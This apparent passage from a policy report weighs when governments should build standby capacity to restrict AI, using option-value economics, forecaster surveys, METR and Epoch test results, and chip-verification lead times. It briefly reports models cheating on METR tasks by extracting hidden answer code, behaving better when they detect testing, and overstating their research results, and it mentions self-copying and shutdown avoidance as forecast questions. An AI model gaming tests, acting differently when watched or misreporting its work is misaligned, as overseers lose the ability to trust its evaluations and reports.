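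In Pindyck's framework, the threshold for adopting the policy is lower for a pollutant that disappears more slowly, so irreversible damage is still a reason to act sooner. But more uncertainty always means more delay in this framework, because adopting the policy commits the government to cuts for the whole future, while waiting a month adds only a month's pollution. Pindyck acknowledges that assuming the whole cost is sunk may be extreme.

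In *A remark on R.S. Pindyck* (2011), Framstad showed that Pindyck's solution fails when damage rises with the square of the amount of pollution, but confirmed it for the simpler case that produces the $32. Balikcioglu, Fackler and Pindyck described the error and solved such problems numerically in *Solving optimal timing problems in environmental economics* (2011).

### Later studies

Later work looks more closely at where the information comes from. Gerlagh and Liski (2018), in *Carbon prices for the next hundred years*, assume that warming itself reveals how harmful it is. In their model, the carbon price should rise faster than the economy while warming is too slight to show its long-run cost, and more slowly than the economy once warming starts to provide information. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* (2014) adds that cutting emissions helps show whether people are causing the warming,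 which gives even skeptics a reason to cut. Raising emissions would also be informative, but irreversible.

*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a pattern that fits many of these results. Waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if learning is slow and the climate might soon pass a *tipping point*, after which it changes abruptly. The paper concludes from earlier studies that irreversible warming usually matters more in realistic models, which supports introducing a carbon tax soon. Not all economists accept this reading, which is more confident than Ulph and Ulph's. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) still calls the combined effect of uncertainty and the two irreversibilities ambiguous.

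*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) finds that minimizing worst-case regret favors faster emissions cuts, where regret is the gap between a policy's outcome and the outcome the best policy would have had. But the policies in the study never adjust to new information, so it doesn't show whether expecting to learn is a reason to act sooner.

### Applying the results to standby capacity

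The climate models give ambiguous results about how much to restrict today. That ambiguity applies to a government deciding how fast to let AI spread, but less to one deciding whether to build standby capacity. This is because the original result still holds when one option fixes everything that follows and the other leaves the later decision open. Epstein proved that in such cases the prospect of better information is never a reason to switch to the option that rules out later choices. A government faces this kind of choice if it could not build the capacity in time after a warning, because not building now would mean not restricting later. If a rushed build could succeed, waiting also leaves the later decision open, and the prospect of better information might favor either course.

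Sunk costs are still a reason not to act early, but a weaker one for hiring inspectors than for passing a permanent licensing law, which would resemble Pindyck's policy. Pindyck's reason for delay would also be weaker for AI if waiting a month could cause a single large loss instead of a little more damage. The tipping-point results also support this, so the case for having the capacity ready should grow with the chance of an abrupt and permanent loss. Models differ on how much. Pindyck describes one, by Urvashi Narain and Anthony Fisher, in which a catastrophe permanently destroys all welfare, and says that this kind of uncertainty does little more than raise the discount rate.

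The climate models of Ha-Duong, Pindyck, and Gollier and colleagues, like most of the AI models, include no build time, so governments can impose emissions cuts as soon as they decide to.

Suppose the invented country's possible loss is $12 billion and it cannot cut emissions without inspectors, who take ten years to train. If it does nothing, it loses $3 billion on average. If it starts training now, it can make the whole cut in the second decade if the news is bad, at an average cost of $2.5 billion. Having the inspectors is therefore worth $500 million, before the cost of training them. If the country waits for the news before training them, they will be ready too late to help. If no news is coming, even inspectors who are ready on time are worth nothing, because the country would not pay $10 billion for a cut that prevents an average loss of $3 billion.

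## Forecasts and surveys: how much will be learned, and how soon

A government thinking about standby capacity for AI needs evidence that could change its plan, and needs it before the loss occurs. Climate scientists can use decades of measurements to judge how fast they are learning. For AI, there are some surveys of forecasters, some tests of what models can do, and nearly four years of hindsight since a well-known call for a pause.

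### Would new evidence change anyone's mind?

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. It published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The "concerned" participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance at 20 percent. The skeptics, mainly superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests), put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much after weeks of reading and debating each other's arguments.

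The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that a leading model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that such a question could be expected, on average, to close about 5 percent of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of roughly 20.

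This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that evidence will produce a consensus by 2030, but an option can be valuable without a consensus if new evidence could change somebody's decision. Suppose that a restriction would prevent the catastrophe entirely and would cost a tenth as much as the catastrophe, so that it is worthwhile above a probability of 10 percent. The concerned group's estimates are well above 10 percent and the skeptics' are far below it, so a shift of about a point would not change either group's decision. The institute chose these people because they disagreed so strongly. A government's estimate is more likely to be somewhere in between, where the same news could matter a good deal. The 5 percent is also an average over the possible answers, and an unlikely answer might move people much further.

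The groups' forecasts were closer over a longer period. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. A large part of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon the danger will come.

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a larger monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts. In the spring of 2026 the institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. According to the institute's *Experts and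 Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 74 percent of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15 percent went up by more than that and 11 percent went down by more. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. One level is a big step, so people who stayed within it may still have changed their minds, but it is striking that the same nine months of news pushed some people sharply up and others sharply down.

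Those months brought surprises. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. (A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved three between them.) In the spring survey, the median expert forecast that by the end of 2026 a model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success. Before that survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

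Past accuracy does not show which side to believe about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 and that had come due by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks.

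The best sign that new information could matter comes from asking experts to estimate the risk from AI under different futures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) compares a slow future, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, with a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical tasks. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent in the slow future and 10 percent in the rapid one. Learning which future has arrived would therefore affect the decision of someone who would restrict AI at a 5 percent risk, but not of someone whose threshold is 1 percent or 20 percent.

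Some evidence has already changed minds quickly. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent forecaster of AI progress, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

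Even a surprise of that size was stronger evidence on some questions than on others. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) shifted strongly toward expecting full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately toward expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards until it produces superintelligence. Acceleration requires better models to provide more research labor, more labor to produce more research, and more research to produce better models. Davidson thinks the METR report is strong evidence that better models provide a lot more labor. A doubling of speed also rules out the strictest view, that extra labor is useless without extra computing power. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later, and only further automation would show whether it does.

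### How much warning the tests give

METR's best-known measurement is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, most of them in software, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days). The doubling time has been shrinking. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

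A government can compare this pace with the time it needs to build standby capacity. Suppose that takes two years. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow a hundredfold in that time, from 27 hours to about 2,700, which is more than a year of full-time work. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach about 290 hours, or seven weeks' work. On the faster trend, if officials waited for a worrying test result before they started building, that result would be a poor guide to what AI could do by the time they finished.

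METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or a little over four months of progress at the current pace.

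Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff give to AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work doubled as fast as on METR's tasks, a 33-fold gap would put real work about 18 months behind the tests. That extra time would help a government that needs two years to build its capacity, but it is little reason to relax. The lag would be longer if horizons on real work are growing more slowly than on the tests, as Naam finds they did at OpenAI between June and October.

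The tests are also getting harder to run. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the strongest models had nearly exhausted its task suite by early 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, reports having guessed in January that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. A model released soon afterwards scored about 12 hours, but so few tasks were hard enough to test it that the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's trials of how much AI speeds up programmers probably understated the effect, since some developers declined to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to do that work faster.

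Models can spoil the measurements too. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. METR has also found that models can usually tell when they are being tested, and that they behave better when they can tell. Officials therefore can't be sure that a model with a reassuring result would behave the same way unobserved.

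The open question that matters most for timing is how well progress on checkable tasks carries over to work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On tasks from Epoch AI's staff, such as planning a research project, the best models earned 65 percent of the available marks, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In an earlier, smaller trial, the models of the day had failed every task.

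The models did worse on Epoch AI's most direct test of automated research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe giving models a problem that a recent human paper had solved with a new training technique, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The models had never seen the paper. They ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully succeeding, but they already knew of the technique, and a test of this kind is no longer useful once models have read the paper it relies on.

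The Epoch test covers a single technique, so it is weak evidence on its own. It is also compatible with METR's finding about Anthropic, because models can double a research team's speed by writing its code and running its experiments even if they cannot come up with the next idea. A government that watched only for fully automated research could therefore miss a large acceleration in research that people still lead.

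Forecasts of when AI research will be fully automated are far apart. IFP cites statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that point to 2028, and a simple METR model in which AI can do over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, which comes close to full automation by the end of 2027. The expert panel answered a broader question about AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work for at most five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gives this an 80 percent chance before 2100 and, if it happens, expects it around 2050.

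| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's extrapolation | Nearly full automation of Anthropic's research | End of 2027 |
| Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic | Full automation of AI research | 2028 |
| METR's simple model | Over 99 percent of AI research tasks | 2032 |
| Median expert on the panel | Nearly all desk work | 2050 |

If a government began building capacity today and took two years, the capacity would be ready at the end of 2028. That is too late on the two earliest forecasts, in good time on METR's model, and two decades early on the panel's forecast. The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones, and automating all desk work is harder than automating one kind of research. The panel also answered in the spring, before METR's November reports. But the median expert's own middle range for the date runs from 2039 to 2065, so uncertainty would remain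 even if everyone were forecasting the same milestone.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by about a hundred experts backed by some 30 governments, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities can jump before scientists understand the risks. If governments act early on thin evidence, their measures may be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared, and for some harms it may already be too late. The review describes two partial solutions: safeguards that take effect when tests show a particular danger, and rules that make developers demonstrate safety before release. Both need tests and testers in place beforehand. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip calls the METR chart a key reference for the review, so the difficulty of measuring the newest models affects the public evidence that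 governments share.

Much of the evidence isn't public. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's testers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. It adds that much of the evidence had several plausible readings even for people who had seen it. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace of progress had barely changed apart from a single jump. Anthropic's unreleased models made that argument untenable. An official without inside access would have learned of the acceleration months later than Anthropic did, or would have had to take METR's word for it.

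A government that waits for a survivable AI disaster, which might seem a more convincing warning than any test, may well wait past the dates when AI companies expect to automate their research. The panel's median expert thinks there is a 62 percent chance that AI will cause a disaster of this size, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050. If it happens, the same expert gives a 25 percent chance that it will come by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2035. Multiplying these gives a rough probability of 16 percent by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035.

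The panel's other figures are more encouraging about timing. In the rapid future, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. About nine-tenths of the danger therefore comes after 2030, when it would already be obvious that AI had advanced rapidly. Panelists said that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt, and some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe on this scale could happen.

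The absence of disasters so far is weaker evidence. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each uneventful year is a reason for confidence. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, warn against the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. A count of past events gives no information about the last group. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team, trained like insurance underwriters, estimate the odds and the losses. This is an inexpensive way of learning by waiting because it needs no new AI model, but nobody can check the resulting estimates against a record.

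### What nearly four years without a pause taught

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, and no lab stopped. The years since give a rough idea of how much a pause would have delayed learning.

Much of what people now know about the risks came from stronger models. METR's trials found that the models of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down and that later ones sped them up, and studying GPT-4 could not have shown when that change would come. The same is true of the cheating that METR caught in June and the breakout of OpenAI's models in July. In biology, Carpenter and colleagues describe a RAND exercise, published in 2024, in which teams playing attackers planned a biological attack about as well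 without a language model as with one. That result was sound, but the models it tested are now out of date. By August 2026 IFP could cite research showing that models can design working viral genomes and beat human virologists on questions about laboratory problems.

Other lessons did not depend on scaling up. METR first published its time-horizon method in 2025 and applied it to models going back to 2019, so someone could have developed it during a pause. The forecasting studies needed only forecasters. A six-month pause in 2023 might have brought such work forward, although nothing in the letter guaranteed that labs would spend the time on it.

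Some people who now urge governments to prepare for slowing AI down are glad that nobody paused AI development between 2022 and 2025. They argue that AI brought real benefits and no catastrophe in those years, and that working with advanced systems taught researchers things that may help them make later ones safe. They add that each further advance now carries more risk relative to what researchers learn from it. Their position matches the models of learning by doing, in which experiments are worthwhile while people can still undo the harm.

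There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this argument. Going without a pause may have been a bad gamble even though it turned out well, because nobody in 2023 could know that the next several generations of models would cause no catastrophe. A six-month pause would also have delayed the lessons from stronger models by only about six months, which is a modest loss. The better argument that a pause was premature is that people would have spent it studying GPT-4, from which they could have learned little about the dangers that now worry them most.

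But besides a pause, the letter called for capable regulators, tracking of the most powerful systems and large pools of computing power, and an auditing system. These make up most of standby capacity, and building them would not have delayed any model. The hindsight argument therefore counts only against the pause. Governments neither imposed a pause nor built this capacity on any significant scale, so the years when waiting to restrict AI did little harm passed without their gaining much ability to restrict it later.

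### What the timing of the news does to the value

The break-even example uses invented figures, with a 10 percent chance of danger and a crash build that would finish two years late. If the government is sure to learn the truth in time, building early gains $20.4 billion on average, before costs. It costs $8.4 billion, made up of $3 billion for building and upkeep and $5.4 billion for expected misuse. If clear news might not arrive in time, and the government does nothing without it, the gain shrinks in proportion to the chance of such news while the cost stays the same. Early building is then worthwhile only if that chance is above 41 percent. Without the risk of misuse, the threshold would be 15 percent.

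Standby capacity is most valuable if clear evidence comes months before the loss. A government that watched METR's trend closely and acted on it would get roughly that much notice. Years of notice would remove most of the capacity's value, as the break-even table showed. A government might have that long if the panel's median date of 2050 is right and the signs build up gradually.

If the first clear evidence is the catastrophe itself, or if it stays inside a company until the damage is done, standby capacity cannot help a government that insists on clear evidence, yet it still costs money and can still be misused. Such a government could lower its standard of proof, but false alarms can then wipe out the gain, as the example of imperfect warnings showed. It could also fund the parts of the capacity that reveal evidence earlier. Testers with the access that METR had at Anthropic, and a legal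 duty on companies to report incidents, could bring some evidence to light in time. That would make them worth something even if the government never restricted anything.

*Persistent disagreement.* The 2023 forecasters expected to remain far apart whatever they learned by 2030, and the panel's members reacted in opposite ways to the same nine months of developments. If the officials who decide on activation are equally unlikely to be swayed, new evidence will not change what they do, and the capacity has no quasi-option value. People who already think the danger justifies a restriction still have reason to want the capacity, but for restricting AI now, while people who will never be convinced have no use for it and must bear the risk of its misuse. Only people who can say in advance what evidence would change their minds, and who have some chance of seeing it, can defend the capacity as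 an option.

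## Engineering estimates of build times and costs

A few months' notice is enough only if a government can finish the missing parts of its capacity in that time. The break-even example assumed that a crash build would be two years late, but build times run from a few weeks for a software update to most of a decade for new features inside chips. Engineers have built very little of this capacity so far, so nearly all the published figures come from interviews or expert judgment.

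### Changing the chips

Many proposals for verification start with the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models, because developing a powerful model requires many of them. The time it takes to add a feature depends on where it goes. According to one informal estimate, based on personal experience and conversations with semiconductor companies, new software or firmware (the built-in code that controls a chip) could take a few weeks, but more realistically one or two months. Adding a small controller to the circuit board that holds the chip might take a few months, though changing the board's memory depends on suppliers who are already stretched. A change to the chip itself takes more than two years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a similar figure, two to three years, for major changes to a chip's architecture.

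A company can update firmware at any time, but it has to settle a chip's design long before production. Nvidia plans to release its Feynman chips in 2028. On the estimate above, those chips could include a new verification feature only if Nvidia accepted the change during 2026. The first models trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips came about a year after the chips were released, so even then the feature would not affect a training run until about 2029.

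The most ambitious proposal is on-chip metering, a tamper-resistant counter that records how much computation a chip has done, so that inspectors can check whether a developer has kept to a limit on training. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) cites estimates that the leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop the meters, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. The estimates come from a 2024 think tank report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. If work began today, the meters would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. That is years after the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to have automated AI research, but long before the expert panel's median date for automating desk work.

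One design would scatter 10,000 security circuits across an Nvidia H100 and use less than 1 percent of the chip's area. Protecting the counter from the chip's owner is much harder than finding space for the circuits. A rival scheme uses a sealed security processor, and its designers think reaching a high standard of protection could take several years. Nvidia's chips already contain performance counters that could be used sooner, but engineers meant them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest choice against an owner who wants to cheat.

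Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms of this kind into four levels of readiness. Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work, not on tests, and preferred the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Among the mechanisms that let one party check another's claims, only physical inspection is ready to use now. The other mechanisms that are ready now mostly rely on existing arrangements, such as cloud companies' billing records and export controls.

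### The chips already in use

A meter cannot be added to a chip after it leaves the factory, so each month of sales without meters adds to the number of chips that would have to be replaced for on-chip metering to work on them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, cites a study estimating that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-center chips in 2023. The report predicts that the number in use worldwide will reach the tens of millions.

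Chips made without meters are the part of standby capacity closest to Arrow and Fisher's cleared forest. Suppose that the world's AI computing power doubles every year, that all new chips have meters from a certain date, and that no old chips are retired. Chips without meters would provide half of the total after one year, a quarter after two and about 6 percent after four. That is roughly consistent with the four years that Aarne and his coauthors allow for deployment.

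Although the old, unmetered chips become a smaller share of all computing power, their total capacity stays the same. If they were enough to train a dangerous model when metering began, they would still be enough four years later, and better algorithms would by then get more out of them. The problem fades only as the chips fail or become too expensive to run.

The loss affects metering far more than the other tools. Officials can still use software to check where an old chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Inspectors can also visit old chips, and engineers can attach monitoring devices to the equipment around them. A government that expects these methods to work loses less from each year of sales.

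Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already lets customers prove where their chips are. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, and that Nvidia will make it compulsory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. That is a real start, but 100,000 is under 3 percent of what Nvidia shipped in 2023, and a chip's location doesn't show what it is computing.

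There is also a case for developing new chip features slowly, because mistakes in silicon are hard to correct. Ansari points out that if a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware. Some designs would also let an authority slow or disable chips remotely, and many countries would refuse to accept that. A government that rushed such a feature into production would face the risk of misuse for as long as the chips lasted.

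### Verification between countries

Harack and colleagues, more than two dozen researchers led from Oxford, studied what rival countries would need to check each other's data centers. They conclude that countries cannot reliably verify compliance with rules about data-center computing today, but could do so "within a few years if serious efforts are made". Their summary of what is possible assumes five years of such effort. The five-year figure is a judgment, and it depends on governments being willing to pay for the work.

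They describe two ways of doing it. One uses *confidential computing*, a feature of some existing chips that can prove which program ran without revealing the data. The other adds new devices to a data center's network to record a coded fingerprint of the traffic. Each side could later hand over the underlying data for checking, and the fingerprints would show whether it had altered that data. Both also need hardware inspections and a neutral data center that the two sides build and guard together, where the checks can run in private.

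Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy devices outside the chip in as little as several months of focused work. The devices can be simple enough to make in older factories, and each side can inspect them. Neither side can inspect the newest chips this way, because no known method confirms a chip's full design without destroying it. Several months is a best case, though, and they say many questions remain about how hard, slow and expensive it would be to install network devices at scale.

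The precedent is the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. Years before the two governments signed it, engineers began developing the equipment that would check missiles leaving a Soviet factory. Human inspectors did much of the work then and could do so again, but there are too many AI chips to inspect them all often. Inspectors would therefore check each site once in detail and then return for samples. IFP also raises the possibility of AI inspectors, trusted systems that would look through a rival's data, report only whether the rival had broken the agreement, and then erase their memory.

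### Writing the rules

The best evidence on rule-writing comes from the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in May 2025 to detect the smuggling of AI chips. It would require a way to check that chips sold abroad are where they should be, such as timed signals, audits or statements from a trusted company.

The main deadlines in the Chip Security Act are now later than they were in the original bill. Editing marks in a July 2025 draft (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) show that lawmakers moved the first deadline from 180 days after enactment to one year. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compares the original with the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 and suspects that pressure from the chip industry caused the delays. The most detailed schedule is in Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm.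 Print 119–33* (2026), which he put forward in June.

| Step | May 2025 bill | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Report on possible mechanisms | None | 210 days |
| Proposed rule | None | 270 days |
| Mechanism required on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms required | Within about 3 years | Within about 4 years, if officials choose |

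The bill has also become narrower. An earlier version directed officials to assess "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, but the June text leaves them out. It does not direct officials to require a kill switch or any location check that needs hardware changes, although it does not forbid them to. Its requirements cover only chips sent to or moved within other countries, so it would not help the government check American developers at home. It would let the Commerce Department keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it, which could be useful for a later agreement. Rehman objects that this record is optional.

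The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support on December 3 for adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, names the Chip Security Act as one of the three chip bills and describes the chairman's approval as the last one needed.

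If the president signs the bill this month, it will have spent 19 months in Congress, and its main requirement will take effect by December 2027, about two and a half years after the bill was introduced. The rule is modest, and engineers could apparently do what it requires within months. The earlier example of building only the slow parts counted the law as a fast part, ready three months after a warning. Congress would surely hurry in a real emergency, and the White House restricted Anthropic's models in June without a new law. But if a bill with support from both parties takes 19 months, Congress may not manage to create a power to halt training runs in three months.

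The chip industry's statements on feasibility are a poor guide. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia never put that in writing, and Foster wants the bill to pass, but two weeks later the company made its location tool compulsory for some customers, which supports his account. Supporters of verification may underestimate build times by quoting the time needed for a demonstration, when a dependable system would take longer.

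| Part | Published lead time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Weeks, realistically 1 to 2 months | Experience and conversations with chip companies |
| Small addition to a circuit board | A few months | The same |
| Location checks on existing chips | As little as 6 months | Think tank estimate |
| Devices outside the chip | Several months at best | Judgment of Harack and colleagues |
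| Rule on exported chips | 19 months in Congress, then up to 1 year | The calendar and the bill's text |
| Change to the chip itself | More than 2 years | Conversations with chip companies |
| Verified limits on data centers | A few years | Judgment of Harack and colleagues |
| On-chip metering in wide use | 5.5 to 8 years | Think tank estimate, reported by Ansari |

The 19 months is the only measurement in the table.

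### Staff and equipment

IFP proposes a budget for CAISI of at least $84 million a year and a staff of 184. That is about $457,000 per employee, though the budget presumably also has to cover contractors and computing. IFP thinks that managing a response to automated AI research would take a good deal more. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, suggested $50 million to $100 million. CAISI's present funding is about $10 million.

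Money alone would not fill those jobs quickly. IFP wants CAISI's staff to work inside AI companies and advise senior officials, so both sides must trust them. The removal of the center's head in April, after four days in the job, will not have helped recruiting. The shortage is worse in verification, where IFP counted barely 50 people and looser counts are still below 100.

Those few people also lack machines to experiment on. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack can cost more than $3 million. A good cluster for building and attacking prototypes might cost tens of millions. IFP suggests that AI companies and cloud providers lend the equipment, and that a public-private consortium run contests in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements without being caught.

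Location checks are cheap by comparison. Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for several dozen servers at known locations. Transformer reports a larger network of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Both figures come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The gap between them shows how rough they are, but even the higher one is small for a government.

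Five years of CAISI at $84 million a year plus a $50 million cluster would cost less than half a billion dollars. The break-even example assumed $3 billion for everything. Using half a billion instead lowers the break-even probability only from 4.3 to 3.1 percent, because misuse remains the larger cost. The half billion excludes some potentially expensive items, including a neutral data center, an international corps of inspectors and the installation of devices at every large site.

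### What a crisis could speed up

Some people who work on verifying AI agreements think the elaborate tools can wait. They expect governments to take up the problem suddenly, in something like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy and about 15 advisers made the main decisions in thirteen days. Treaties take far longer. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to come into force. These people think a president alarmed about superintelligence would not have five years, so the United States would seek a rough interim deal with China, verified by the means it already had, such as spies, satellites, inspectors and export records. It would then use the time gained to build something better.

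After such a scare, funding would rise sharply. The number of specialists might grow a hundredfold or even a thousandfold, and the newcomers would include veterans of arms control and of defending networks against foreign governments. Special hardware and cryptographic proofs of how a company trained a model would be far easier to develop then, and no government would trust them on the first day of a crisis anyway. The work that cannot wait is whatever officials would use in the first weeks, including inspection protocols, records of where chips have gone, satellite and thermal monitoring, software that lets chips prove their identity, and well-prepared negotiating positions.

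This argument supports building the simple parts of standby capacity early. It rests on the claim that s, the term in the break-even formula for the share of the loss that a late start fails to prevent, is large for the simple tools and small for the elaborate ones. The published lead times support the claim about the simple tools. An inspection protocol costs little to write in advance, and officials without one would have to improvise while the other side hid things or took offense.

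The second half is more doubtful. Crisis funding would certainly fill a testbed with servers and pay for software engineers. It would speed up a new chip much less, because the design has to go through manufacturing and then testing. An emergency order could probably move the work to the front of the queue without making each stage much shorter. The funding also wouldn't help with the millions of chips already in data centers unless somebody replaced them. If staff grew a hundredfold, each of today's specialists would have to guide about a hundred newcomers. Rivals also need time to attack a verification system before they will rely on it, a need that IFP's proposed contests are meant to address.

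AI may shorten some of this work. Models already write most of the code at leading AI companies, so software and firmware should benefit most. Chips would benefit less. If a new chip took 15 months to design and 15 to manufacture and test, using AI to make the design work ten times faster would cut the total from 30 months to 16.5, and no improvement in design alone could bring it below 15. The same models would also speed up the research that governments wanted to restrict, so the warning time might shrink by as much as the build time.

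On-chip metering is therefore the hardest part to time. It cannot help with a danger that arrives before about 2032, whatever governments do now, and by the mid-2030s it may have little useful life left. Metering works only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and Ansari warns that this window is narrowing over about the same period that the engineering would take. Better algorithms would also force officials to keep lowering any limit set in units of computation.

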